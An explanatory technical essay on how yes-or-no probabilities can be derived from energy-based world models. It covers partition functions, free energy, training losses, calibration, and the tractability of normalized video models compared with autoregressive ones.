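# Yes-or-no probabilities from energy-based world models

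## Energies, probabilities and the two kinds of normalization

An energy-based world model is a machine-learning system that scores possible futures by how well they fit the present situation, without giving their probabilities. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University, has argued for energy-based methods for more than twenty years. They are most appealing for video and other sensor data, where probabilities are very hard to compute. However, the scores are in arbitrary units, so a score alone does not give the probability that, for example, a bridge will hold.

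A *world model* is a learned model that predicts how situations may develop. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, describe it as predicting the next state of the world from the current state and an imagined action. A *future* is one complete possible outcome, such as one full video or sensor record. A *proposition* is a statement that is true or false in each future. For example, "The cup breaks" is true in some videos of a cup near a table's edge and false in others.

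*Energy* is the number that the model gives to a possible future in a given situation, with lower numbers for futures more compatible with that situation. The definition goes back to *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006), which applies it to any pair of an observed thing and a thing to predict. Using such a model normally means searching for the candidate with the lowest energy. Training adjusts the energies so that outcomes that occurred get lower values than outcomes that did not.

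In recent systems the energy is often a prediction error. Terver, Balestriero and colleagues build small world models of this kind in *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026). One network turns each video frame into a representation, a compressed description of the situation. A second network predicts the next representation from the current one and an action. The energy is the squared distance between that prediction and the representation of the actual next frame.

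### From energies to probabilities

A standard formula from statistical physics, the Gibbs distribution, turns energies into probabilities:

P(future | situation) = exp(−βE) / Z

The numerator, exp(−βE), is a future's *weight*, a positive number that shrinks as the energy E grows. Z, the *partition function*, is the sum of the weights of all futures. Normalizing means dividing by Z so that the probabilities add to one. The positive constant β sets how strongly weight depends on energy, and its inverse, 1/β, is the *temperature*.

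Suppose somebody has nudged a cup towards the edge of a table, and that only three futures are possible.

| Future | Energy | Weight at β = 1 | Probability at β = 1 | Probability at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup stays on the table | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 | 0.867 |
| The cup falls and breaks | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 | 0.117 |
| The cup falls and survives | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 | 0.016 |

At β = 1 the three weights add up to Z = 0.553, and each probability is a weight divided by that sum. The proposition "the cup leaves the table" is true in the second and third futures, so its probability is 0.245 + 0.090, or about 34%. At β = 2 the same energies give 13%, and at β = 0.5 they give 49%. The order of the three futures doesn't change with β, so a program that outputs only the best guess would pick "stays on the table" every time.

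Adding 10 to all three energies would not change the probabilities, because every weight would shrink by the same factor and so would Z. The zero point of the energy scale is therefore arbitrary, but the size of its units matters a great deal. We can also compare two futures without knowing Z. Staying on the table is e (about 2.7) times as likely as breaking, however many other futures there are. A Purdue University textbook chapter, *Learning Energy-Based Models*, explains more generally that without the normalizer we can't give any single item a probability, but we can tell how probable any two items are relative to each other.

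Ordinary training does not fix the units. Terver and colleagues, for instance, keep their representations from shrinking to a constant by penalizing any coordinate whose standard deviation falls below a target, typically 1. A target of 2 would tend to make squared errors about four times as large. At a fixed β, the probabilities would then be much more extreme, though the model would contain no more information about the world.

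The formula fails for some energies. When futures vary continuously, Z becomes an integral, which must be finite. *Loss Functions for Energy-Based Models*, a set of 2004 lecture slides by LeCun and Huang, gives a small example in which the model should learn that Y equals X squared. One version of the energy rises quadratically as Y moves away from the right value, which corresponds to a Gaussian bell curve. Another version levels off. Both have their minimum in the same place, so they return the same answers. But in the second version the weight never drops below a fixed positive amount, so the integral over an unlimited range of Y is infinite and the model has no probabilistic equivalent.

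### Calibration

LeCun and colleagues call energies "uncalibrated", meaning that the units are arbitrary and that energies from two separately trained models are not comparable. The word has a different sense in statistics, which is the one that matters for answers to questions. A system's answers are *calibrated* in this sense if about 70% of the propositions to which it gives a probability of 70% prove true, and the same match holds at every other probability.

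Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no one can judge it from a single answer. It is also a fairly modest requirement. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. That forecaster still avoids the danger of poor calibration, such as giving a 1% chance to events that happen one time in five.

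Normalized numbers need not be calibrated. The cup example gave 34% against 66% at one temperature and 13% against 87% at another. Each pair adds to one, and over many similar cups at most one of the two can match the frequency of falls. LeCun and colleagues say as much in their tutorial: whether the resulting numbers are good probability estimates depends on how the energy was learned from data, and the conversion formula cannot rescue a badly learned one. (The temperature counts as part of the energy here, since β only ever appears multiplied by E.)

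### One addition against a sum over all videos

Normalizing the scores for a yes-or-no question takes only one addition and two divisions. If a system has a positive score for "yes" and another for "no", it adds the two and divides each by their sum. With the weights above, the scores for "the cup leaves the table" are 0.185 and 0.368, so the system divides each by 0.553.

Normalizing over futures means adding up the weights of all possible futures, and there are far too many to add one at a time. A single grey image of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take about 10^9864 different forms, and it might be just one frame of a long video. An exact formula for the total would solve the problem, as it does for a Gaussian, which spreads over infinitely many values, but no such formula is known for an energy computed by a large neural network.

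Both operations are called normalization, and much confusion about "unnormalized" world models comes from conflating them. LeCun's statements illustrate the difference well, because what he declines to normalize has changed over two decades.

### What LeCun has said, from 2004 to 2026

In their 2004 slides, LeCun and Huang write that "we should never, ever, EVER have to normalize anything over X". X is the input, which the machine always observes, such as the pixels of a photograph, and Y is the output, such as the label "truck". They are objecting to generative classifiers, which learn how probable each possible image is given a label, and whose probabilities must therefore add to one over all possible images. This is a great deal of unnecessary work for someone who already has the photograph and wants only the label, and LeCun and Huang call it "useless, difficult, and restrictive". Three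 slides earlier, they state without objection that P(Y | X) must be normalized over Y.

A yes-or-no answer is a Y, so the famous sentence, as its terms are defined, has no bearing on whether a system may scale its values for the two answers to add to one.

On the same slide, though, LeCun and Huang ask why anyone who only wants to pick the best Y should have to estimate P(Y | X) correctly over its full range, when it is enough for the maximum to be in the right place. On their last slide they call the normalization of probabilistic models "an unnecessary aggravation". This is a reasonable view for choosing actions, and current practice supports it. The planner that Terver and colleagues use samples candidate action sequences, weights each one by exp(−energy), where the energy is now the distance from the goal, and shifts its search towards those with higher weights. It needs only the relative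 weights of the sampled candidates. In a simulated navigation task it succeeded in 97% of trials without producing the probability of any event.

However, the doubt about normalized answers applies only if good decisions are all anyone cares about. In their 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues distinguish several uses of a model: picking the best answer, ranking the answers, detecting whether a given answer fits, and estimating a full conditional distribution. They say people need the last of these when the output goes to a human decision-maker or to another, separately built system. Energies with arbitrary units are unsuitable in those cases, and the only consistent remedy they see is a normalized probability distribution over the possible outputs. They add that probabilistic modeling has major drawbacks and that designers should avoid it when the application does not require it.

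The later talks are about predicting video, and their notation is easy to misread. In *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) uses x for the observed past and present and y for the future. The huge, continuous object is now the output to predict, whereas in 2004 it was the input photograph. The old advice not to normalize over the input therefore doesn't help. A fully probabilistic video forecaster needs the sum over all futures, which it has no way to compute, while the 2004 sum over all images was unnecessary. LeCun writes that "Probabilistic models are intractable in high-dim continuous domains" and recommends abandoning them in favor of energy-based models.

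The change was gradual. The 2006 tutorial already mentions image restoration, where the answer Y is itself an image, and describes the partition function in such cases as impossible to compute when the integral has no analytical solution. In slides on predicting a partly unpredictable world, LeCun (2022) wrote that probabilistic models "are intractable in continuous domains", which is nearly the 2025 sentence. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, explain that a language model can list a probability for every word in its dictionary, but that a list covering every possible next frame, or even every possible run of the next hundred words, is not feasible. They also acknowledge that uncertainty becomes hard to interpret in an energy-based setting and that the outputs of different models are no longer comparable.

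In *World Models*, the slides of an April lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) repeats the advice to abandon probabilistic models. LeCun adds that world models should not generate video but should predict in an abstract representation space that leaves out the unpredictable detail. In the conversation with Manyika, published the same year, LeCun calls a probability distribution over all possible video frames "mathematically intractable". However, some developers cut video into small pieces, called tokens, and predict them the way a language model predicts words, and a model of that sort can have normalized probabilities. In the same conversation, LeCun objects to these systems on practical grounds, saying that they do not work very well because the details of a video are not predictable from the input.

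The statements on video all concern a distribution over futures. They don't rule out a distribution over "yes" and "no", but they also don't give a way to obtain one from energies.

### A system that needs the number

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed the Scientist AI, which combines a world model with a question-answering system (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*). The question-answering system, called the Predictor, returns a probability for a statement in a context. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) includes calibration in its definition of the Predictor's honesty.

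Ranking the answers would not be enough for one intended use of the system, as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the probability of harm passes a threshold. "No harm" is the more likely answer whether that probability is 1% or 40%, so a model that only picks the lowest-energy answer would treat the two actions alike. This is an example of the case that the 2006 tutorial sets apart, in which the output goes to a person or another system and has to mean the same thing every time.

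The world model in Bengio's proposal generates causal theories of the data, so putting an energy-based model of video underneath the Predictor would depart from the published design. The change is natural to consider if LeCun is right about which models can cope with sensor data. Such a model returns only an energy for each future in a given situation. The Predictor receives a situation and a proposition and has to return a single probability p. Across all the questions people ask it, propositions that get a p near 0.7 should prove true about 70% of the time, and likewise at other levels.

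The conditions needed for that to happen may apply to the energies themselves, to the temperature, or to the procedure that reduces the energies of a vast number of futures to one score for "yes" and one for "no". Making the two scores add to one is the last step, and it is just as easy when the scores are badly wrong.

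## Computing a yes-or-no probability from energies

The Gibbs distribution gives a probability to each future, and the probability of a proposition is the sum over the futures in which it is true. Call those futures the yes-set and all the others the no-set. The *total* of an answer is the sum of the weights, exp(−βE), of the futures in its set. Dividing by the partition function Z gives P(yes) = total(yes) / Z. Every future belongs to exactly one of the two sets, so Z is simply the two totals added together:

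P(yes) = total(yes) / (total(yes) + total(no))

It is often convenient to put the totals back on the scale of energies. The *free energy* of a set of futures is F = −(1/β) log(total), which is the energy that a single future would need in order to weigh as much as the whole set. Replacing each total by exp(−βF) gives

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(F_no − F_yes)))

This is the logistic function, the S-shaped curve used in logistic regression, applied to β(F_no − F_yes), where F_no and F_yes are free energies. That quantity is the log-odds, log(p/(1−p)). For the nudged cup at β = 1, the free energy is 1.687 for "leaves the table" and 1 for "stays", so the log-odds are −0.687, which again gives a probability of 0.335.

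LeCun and colleagues derive the same result for models with latent variables, which are quantities the model uses but the user doesn't ask about. In one of their examples, a face detector outputs "face" or "no face", and the latent variable is the position of the face. In our case, the output is "yes" or "no" and the latent variable is the entire future. (One formula in their tutorial omits the minus sign in the free energy, but the later ones include it.) The problem also arises in language, when a model gives energies to whole sentences. *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing* (2024) shows that the probability of the next word is then a ratio of two sums, each with the same form as a partition function.

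Only the ratio of the two totals matters, so there is no need to know Z separately. Adding up both totals one future at a time still takes as much work as computing Z, because together they contain every future once. The ratio is still the better target, because physicists have for decades used methods that estimate a difference of free energies without knowing either total.

### Counting futures as well as energies

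Suppose a glass falls off a shelf. It stays whole in one future, with energy 0, and breaks in 100 futures, each with energy 2 and its own pattern of fragments. The proposition is "the glass breaks".

At β = 1, total(no) is 1 and total(yes) is 100 × 0.1353 = 13.53, so P(yes) = 13.53 / 14.53 = 0.93. A program that compared only the lowest energy on each side, 2 for yes and 0 for no, would give P(yes) = 0.12. The glass is more likely to break than stay whole because there are a hundred possible patterns of fragments, although each pattern is much less likely than the glass staying whole.

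| β | total(no) | total(yes) | P(yes) from the totals | P(yes) from the lowest energies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 13.53 | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.83 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.002 |

The free energy of n futures with the same energy E is E − (log n)/β. At β = 1, the hundred broken glasses therefore have the same total weight as one future with an energy of −2.6. The second term lowers the free energy as the number of futures grows, but it shrinks as β increases. In the limit of infinite β it vanishes, and the free energy becomes the lowest energy in the set. LeCun and colleagues point out this limit, and they usually take the minimum over the latent variable, summing only when its best value is ambiguous. Taking the minimum makes sense for a face detector, since a face is normally in one place, but with video the best value is normally ambiguous, because no single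 video of a breaking glass can represent all the others.

In *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, Dai and Du (2026) combine two energies into an energy for "either A or B" by adding the weights, and note that the result differs from the plain minimum by at most log 2, or about 0.7. With n futures, the difference can be as large as log n at β = 1. For the 10^9864 possible grey images of 64 by 64 pixels, log n is about 22,700, whereas a gap of 2 between energies was enough to make the program in the example give a misleading answer. Comparing minima works only if the combined energy falls below the minimum by about the same amount for yes as for no.

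The temperature also matters more than it did for single futures. Changing β never altered the ranking of the three cups, but here raising it from 1 to 3 moves the answer from 93% to 20%, crossing 50% at about β = 2.3. The argument that decisions don't depend on the units of energy therefore holds for choosing a future, but not for choosing an answer that many futures share. We also can't correct a wrong β by rescaling the log-odds afterwards, because they are +2.6 at β = 1 and −1.4 at β = 3, and multiplying by a positive factor can't change their sign.

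Nothing in the energies themselves says which row of the table is right. LeCun, in *Energy-Based Models*, the notes of a 2020 lecture, tells students that they need to calibrate β to fit the model. This takes data: if 93 out of 100 such glasses break, β = 1 is the right value, and if only 20 break, β = 3 is. (Rescaling a finished energy gap on recorded outcomes is a simpler procedure, with its own limits.)

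### What training has to secure

Even with a good β, the probabilities of all propositions are right only if every energy difference is right. For any two futures a and b, β(E_b − E_a) must equal log(P(a)/P(b)), where P is the true probability. LeCun and Huang write the same condition as E = C − (1/β) log P, where C is an arbitrary constant. If some differences are wrong, a single proposition may still get the right probability by luck, if the errors within the two sets cancel.

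Most uses of an energy-based model require much less from training than computing a probability does. In the slides for their 2006 tutorial, LeCun and colleagues describe what training must achieve for each of the tutorial's four kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Example | What training must achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Which future fits best? | The correct answer gets the lowest energy |
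| Ranking | Does this future fit better than that one? | The energies are in the right order |
| Detection | Does this future fit at all? | Energy rises as the fit gets worse, so that a threshold works |
| Conditional density | How probable is each future? | The differences of energies are "just so" |

A calibrated yes-or-no answer belongs in the last row, although it sounds like a decision, because even a perfect ranking of the futures does not determine the probability. If the energy of every broken-glass future rises from 2 to 5, the order of the 101 futures stays the same, but P(yes) at β = 1 falls from 0.93 to 0.40.

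Whether training gets the differences right depends on the loss, the penalty that it minimizes. Many energy-based models use a margin loss, and the best-known of these is the hinge loss:

loss = max(0, m + E(what occurred) − E(lowest-energy alternative))

The loss is zero when the energy of the outcome that occurred is lower than that of its closest rival by at least the margin m. Suppose there are two outcomes, "breaks" and "stays whole", and that glasses from a certain shelf break in 90% of falls. Let g be the energy of "stays whole" minus the energy of "breaks". When g is between −m and m, the average loss is 0.9(m − g) + 0.1(m + g) = m − 0.8g, so training increases g. Beyond m, only the 10% of falls in which the glass survived contribute to the loss, which now increases with g, so g settles at exactly m.

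With glasses that break in 60% of falls, the average loss is m − 0.2g and the gap again settles at m. If m and β are both 1, the Gibbs formula gives 73% in each case, because the model has learned which outcome is more common but not by how much.

Some margin losses retain a little more information about the frequency. The square-square loss penalizes the squared energy of the outcome that occurred, plus the square of any amount by which the other outcome's energy falls below m. For the same two shelves, it leaves energy gaps of 0.8m and 0.2m, but with m = 1 the formula converts these into 69% and 55% instead of 90% and 60%.

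The negative log-likelihood loss trains the gap between the two energies to match the log-odds. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Gibbs formula gives to the outcome that occurred. As LeCun and colleagues explain, each training step lowers the energy of that outcome and raises the energies of all outcomes, each in proportion to its current probability under the model. On the first shelf, training lowers the energy of "breaks" in 90% of the examples and raises it in all of them by an amount proportional to P(breaks). These changes balance when P(breaks) is 0.9. The energy gap then equals the log-odds, which are log 9, or 2.2, for the first shelf and log 1.5, or 0.4, for the second.

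This guarantee applies to frequencies in the training data, and it requires a model flexible enough to match them and a computer able to evaluate the loss. It doesn't ensure good probabilities for new kinds of situation. The other losses don't provide this guarantee even on the training data. LeCun and colleagues say that the resulting energy differences are not likelihood ratios, but that this doesn't matter for prediction or decision-making.

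Z cancels when we compute an answer from finished energies, but it remains in the negative log-likelihood we use to fit them. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates this by fitting the width σ of a bell curve to data. The energy of a data point x is x²/(2σ²), which gets smaller as the curve gets wider. Only the log Z term penalizes width. Without it, the best fit would be an infinitely wide curve, with an energy of zero everywhere.

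Several training methods avoid Z, but some of them can misjudge how much probability separate regions hold relative to each other, which a yes-or-no answer depends on. Score matching, used to train the diffusion models that generate images, fits the slope of the energy. Z is a constant, so it doesn't affect the slope. But the slope at a point depends only on the energy nearby. *Statistical Efficiency of Score Matching* (2022) describes a small neural network trained this way on a mixture of two bell curves. When the curves were far apart, the network learned the shape of each almost perfectly and got only their relative weights wrong.

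*A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (OuYang, Grenioux and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) calls this failure "mode blindness". It shows mixtures in which the weight of the left-hand curve ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 while the slopes remain almost identical. Videos of a bridge holding and videos of the same bridge collapsing are likely to form two such separate clusters, and the probability that the bridge holds is then given by their relative weight.

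Their remedy is to add a classification task to score matching. They add different amounts of noise to the data and train the energies at the different noise levels to classify each sample by how much noise it received. The correct classification depends on the relative weights, and they prove that the true distribution is the only minimum of the combined loss. Insensitivity to the weights is therefore a defect of score matching, not of energy-based models in general.

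Contrastive divergence, another popular shortcut, lowers the energy of real data and raises the energy of samples found a few steps away from it. Dai and Du observe that it rarely corrects low-energy regions far from the data. This may be harmless for decisions, since LeCun and colleagues argue that wrong answers don't matter if the search procedure never finds them. But it is a serious problem for totals, because every future in a set contributes to the total, whether or not any search would find it. A remote region of meaningless videos with fairly low energies could therefore outweigh all the realistic ones.

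### Totals that are infinite or impossible to compute

Choosing the lowest-energy future requires only that a lowest one exists. Computing probabilities also requires Z to be greater than zero and finite, as Dai and Du state. LeCun and Huang's energy that levels off does not meet this condition. A simplified version shows the effect on a yes-or-no answer. The energy is 0 on an interval of length 1 and 5 everywhere else, and the proposition is that the outcome lies in the interval. At β = 1, total(yes) is 1, and total(no) is 0.0067 times the length of the remaining range.

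P(yes) is 0.94 if the outcome can vary over a length of 10, 0.13 if it can vary over a length of 1,000, and zero if the range is unlimited. The energies near the interval are the same in all three cases, so P(yes) depends on the chosen range.

The same problem can arise in world models that predict representations. LeCun and colleagues warn about designs that pass the observed input and the outcome through separate networks and use the distance between the outputs as the energy. If the outcome network's output is bounded, the energy is bounded and the problem occurs. Terver and colleagues' world models measure energy in much the same way. Real video has a fixed number of pixels and a limited range of brightness, so the totals are finite, but the vast number of pixel patterns that no camera would record may still dominate them. The common fix is to add a term to the energy that depends only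 on the outcome and grows fast enough to make the integral finite. This term acts as a prior belief about which videos are plausible, so every answer depends on that belief.

The total weight, Z, can also be finite but impossible to compute. In *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions in Energy-Based Sequence Models*, Lin and McCarthy (2022) construct an energy-based model of binary strings for each computer program. Every string gets a small weight, and these weights add up to 1. A string that records a complete, halting run of the program gets an extra weight k. Z is therefore 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever. An algorithm that could compute Z for all these models would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do. They also prove that no randomized algorithm that always finishes can reliably estimate Z to within any fixed factor for every such model.

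Reducing the question to yes or no doesn't make it easier. With k = 1, the proposition "this string records a complete run" has a probability slightly over one half if the program halts, and zero otherwise. Comparing the weights of two given strings is still easy. The result depends on strings of unlimited length, so it doesn't apply to videos of fixed length and resolution. The total weights for those videos can be computed in principle, and the obstacle is the amount of computation required.

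### What counts as one future

When futures vary continuously, a total over them is an integral, which requires a *base measure*, a way of measuring how much of the space a set of futures takes up. Energies don't determine probabilities without a base measure, as a change of variables shows.

Suppose the falling glass can hit the floor at any speed v between 0 and 10 metres per second, and a model gives every speed the same energy. The proposition is that the speed exceeds 5 metres per second. Half of the range lies above 5, so P(yes) = 0.5. Another engineer describes the same impacts by the squared speed, w = v², which runs from 0 to 100, and keeps the energy constant. The proposition becomes w > 25. Three quarters of the range lies above 25, so P(yes) = 0.75.

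Both engineers assign the same energies to the same futures. They disagree because a small step dv in v corresponds to a step dw = 2v dv in w, so equal steps in one are not equal steps in the other. To keep the probabilities the same, the second engineer has to add (1/β) log(2v) to the energy. The weight is then proportional to 1/(2√w), which integrates to 5 from 25 to 100 and to 10 over the whole range, so the probability is again 5/10 = 0.5.

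Finding the lowest-energy future doesn't require a base measure, since relabelling the futures doesn't change which of them has the lowest energy. That may be why descriptions of energy-based models often leave the base measure unstated. The omission is harder to ignore when a model predicts representations. Integrating over representations will generally give a different probability from integrating over video frames, because a small region of representation space may correspond to a huge number of frames, or to very few.

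One way to make the choice explicit is to start from a known distribution p₀ and use the energy only to correct it. Dai and Du write this as P(x) = p₀(x) exp(−E(x)) / Z, where p₀ could be an existing generative model. An energy of zero everywhere then has a definite meaning, which is that P equals p₀.

LeCun raises a more fundamental difficulty in the 2020 lecture. If real data lie on an infinitely thin surface within the space of possible outcomes, the correct density is infinite on the surface and zero just beside it. No neural network can represent such a function, and even if one could, a gradient descent search would have no slope to follow. LeCun concludes that in such cases insisting on a good probabilistic model can be harmful and a smooth energy is more useful.

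This is a strong objection to estimating densities, but a proposition's probability can be defined without one. Even if all the data lie on a thin curve, the share on the yes-side is still a number between 0 and 1. However, smoothing the energy to make the search easier can change that share. If the valley around the yes-futures becomes twice as wide as the valley around the no-futures, with the same depth and shape, it also gets twice the total probability.

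### One model for both answers

The arbitrary constant in the energies cancels in the ratio only if the same model scores both sets of futures. If two separately trained models score the yes-futures and the no-futures, each model has its own constant, and the difference between the constants shifts the log-odds.

Dai and Du give an example of a mixture in which a narrow and a broad distribution are meant to have equal shares. Each energy has its minimum at zero, but adding the weights gives the broad distribution a share of about 0.72 because its partition function is larger. Equal shares require the difference between the two values of log Z, which neither set of energies gives by itself. Separately trained energies may also have different units, in which case no single β is right for both.

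The constant can also vary between situations within a single model. The negative log-likelihood depends only on differences between energies in the same situation, so the outcome that occurred may have an energy of 2 in one situation and 50 in another. LeCun and colleagues stress that we can therefore judge an answer's quality from its energy only by comparing that energy with the energies of all the other answers.

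The partition function cancels only if "yes" and "no" are alternative outputs of the model in the same situation. Writing the answer into the description of the situation therefore does not give the log-odds. Suppose an engineer scores the same video once under "the bridge fails" and once under "the bridge holds", and treats the difference in energy as log-odds. The two descriptions define different situations, each with its own partition function, so the difference in energy also includes an unknown difference in log Z.

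## What is intractable about video futures, and what a normalized model still cannot answer

The formula for a yes-or-no probability needs two totals, and together they cover every possible future. One second of very coarse video might have 16 frames, each a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. That is 65,536 pixels, so there are 256^65,536 possible clips, or about 10^157,826. A computer that had scored a billion billion clips per second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36.

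A model can still have normalized probabilities over videos. The problem is with one way of normalizing, which is to give every clip a weight and then add up the weights.

### Normalizing one pixel at a time

The chain rule of probability avoids the sum over clips by writing the probability of a clip as a product:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here x₁ is the shade of the first pixel, x₂ the shade of the second, and so on. A model that computes these factors one after another is *autoregressive*. For each pixel, its network outputs 256 scores, one per shade, and divides each score's exponential by the sum of all 256 exponentials. Language models work the same way, with words or parts of words in place of pixels.

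Suppose a video has only two pixels, each black or white. The model gives the first pixel a 60% chance of being white. It gives the second a 90% chance of being white if the first is white, and a 20% chance if the first is black.

| First pixel | Second pixel | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 |
| White | Black | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 |
| Black | White | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 |
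| Black | Black | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 |

The four probabilities add to one without being divided by a total over all videos. The two videos that start with white have probabilities that add to 0.6, because 0.6 × (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.6, and the other two add to 0.4 for the same reason. This works for any number of pixels.

For the one-second clip, the autoregressive model computes 65,536 × 256 scores, or about 17 million, instead of 10^157,826. Miranda (2026) explains in *Why Energy-Based Models?* that an autoregressive model normalizes in many small steps, while an energy-based model of whole sequences has to normalize over all possible sequences at once.

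The installments can be as small as yes-or-no questions. Each shade takes 8 bits to store, so the clip is a string of 524,288 bits, and we can ask a question-answering system "Is the next bit 1, given the bits so far?" at each position. Whatever probabilities it returns, multiplying them along each string gives exactly one normalized distribution over clips. The answers cannot contradict each other, because each question concerns a different beginning. (They could contradict the system's answers to other questions, such as whether the last bit is 1.)

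A system that answered all such questions would therefore be a normalized model of video. Anyone who accepts normalized yes-or-no answers to arbitrary questions has no principled reason to reject normalized distributions over digital video.

### What is left of the claim about video

LeCun said in 2025 that probabilistic models are intractable in high-dimensional continuous domains. The partition function of an arbitrary energy function is indeed intractable, but his claim does not hold for all models of digital video, since developers have built autoregressive models that generate good video.

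One of these, ByteDance's *InfinityStar* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2025), generates five-second clips in high definition (720p). A separate network first compresses the video into tokens. The model then predicts the tokens in blocks, from coarse to fine within each clip and from one clip to the next, and the probability of the whole video is the product of the blocks' probabilities. At the finer scales, a token has 64 bits and so about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values. That is too many to list, so the model predicts the bits instead, using a method from an earlier image generator.

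On VBench, a 16-dimension test of video quality, InfinityStar scored 83.74, and HunyuanVideo, a leading model that generates video by gradually removing noise, scored 83.24. This is good evidence that normalized video models are practical, but VBench does not measure calibration. The probabilities also apply to token sequences rather than raw pixels, so a camera recording that the tokens can't reproduce exactly has no probability of its own.

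One reply from a defender of LeCun's position is that the world is continuous even if video files are not. The chain rule also holds for continuous quantities, but then each factor must be a density that integrates to one. Some developers avoid writing down such a density. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) describes systems that generate video frame by frame, producing each frame by removing noise. This readily gives examples of the next frame, but not a list of probabilities. Rounding to 256 shades removes the difficulty, but the probability of any single clip then depends on the rounding.

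I think the reply about irrelevant detail is stronger.

 

Suppose that bridges in a certain kind of clip collapse 90% of the time, and that a model gives collapse a probability of only 50% but gets every other detail's probability right. This mistake raises the model's average log loss, −log(probability given to what occurred), by 0.53 bits per clip. If even 1% of the clip's 524,288 bits are pure noise, the noise adds more than 5,000 bits. Correcting the collapse probability would therefore barely reduce the total loss that training minimizes.

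Liu and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with InfinityStar. A few coarse tokens determine the layout of a scene, while tens of thousands of fine tokens hold local detail. The compressing network tended to store almost everything in the fine tokens, so they randomly discarded some of the finest scales during training, which pushed more information into the coarse tokens. This fix suggests that a normalized model can devote more of its representation to what matters, though LeCun would prefer not to predict the detail at all.

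The last reply concerns compounding error. LeCun argues that if each generated token has a probability ε of going irrecoverably wrong, independently of the others, the chance that T tokens are all correct is (1 − ε)^T. With ε = 0.001, this is 37% for 1,000 tokens and 0.005% for 10,000. Miranda calls this argument "a motivation, not a theorem", because real errors need not be independent or irrecoverable, and their rate need not be constant. *Macro-from-Micro Planning for High-Quality and Parallelized Autoregressive Long Video Generation* (2025) analyzes error differently and finds that when the error per step is small, the total grows with the number of steps, linearly in expectation and quadratically in the worst case.

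Drift is nonetheless a problem in long videos, and *DCARL* (2026) lists it among the main challenges in generating scenes of hundreds to thousands of frames. Developers have reduced it by training models on imperfect histories or, as in *Autoregressive Video Generation beyond Next Frames Prediction* (2025), by predicting blocks that span space and time instead of single frames. A model that drifts is still normalized, but its probabilities for distant events may be inaccurate.

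Some remedies for accumulated error also change the probabilities. *VideoMAR* (2025) lowers the temperature for later frames, which makes the likelier outcomes even likelier. The videos may look better, but the share in which a bridge holds no longer estimates the probability that the original model gives to that event.

### Easy steps and a hard proposition

An autoregressive model can quickly compute the probability of one complete video, or of one particular beginning. But "the cup breaks" is true in a vast number of videos, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a similar example from language, the probability that a text ends in the word "love". With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and texts 20 words long, about 2 × 10^89 texts end in "love".

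*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) shows that a fast, exact way to avoid the sum for all such models would also solve a famously hard counting problem. The proof builds a model from a logical formula.

In the formula "(A or B or C) and (not A or not B)", each variable is true or false. The model writes three random bits for the values of A, B and C, with 1 for true. Each bit is 0 or 1 with probability one half, so every combination has probability 1/8. If these values make the formula true, the model writes an end mark next. If they don't, it writes one of two filler symbols, each with probability one half, and then the end mark.

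| First three bits | Formula | What follows | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001, 010, 011, 100, 101 | True | End mark | 5/8 |
| 000, 110, 111 | False | Filler symbol, then end mark | 3/8 |

The proposition is "the sequence ends at position 4". Its probability is 5/8, because five of the eight combinations satisfy the formula. With m variables instead of three, the same construction gives

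P(the sequence ends at position m + 1) = (number of satisfying combinations) / 2^m

Each step of the model is easy to compute. The first m symbols are coin flips, and the next step puts those m known values into a formula. The model is also normalized by construction. But multiplying the exact probability of this proposition by 2^m gives the number of satisfying combinations, so computing that probability is as hard as counting them. With 300 variables, listing every possible combination would mean going through about 2 × 10^90.

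Counting these combinations is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard"). The class #P contains problems that involve counting solutions, when a computer can check any proposed solution in polynomial time. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in #P.

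Nobody has proved that such a method is impossible. Anthropic's proof of a related result on algebraic circuits leaves this question open, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Being #P-hard also does not mean that a problem must take exponential time. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow reports that OpenAI found an algorithm that counts the solutions of formulas with clauses of bounded length in less than exponential time. Its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

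The difficulty comes from asking about a later symbol without knowing the earlier ones. If we know the first m bits, the model gives the probability of the end mark immediately. Pachet and Roy contrast this easy case with conditions on the future, which require a sum over all the ways a sequence might continue. Their result concerns exact answers, and running the model repeatedly would still give a good estimate of 5/8.

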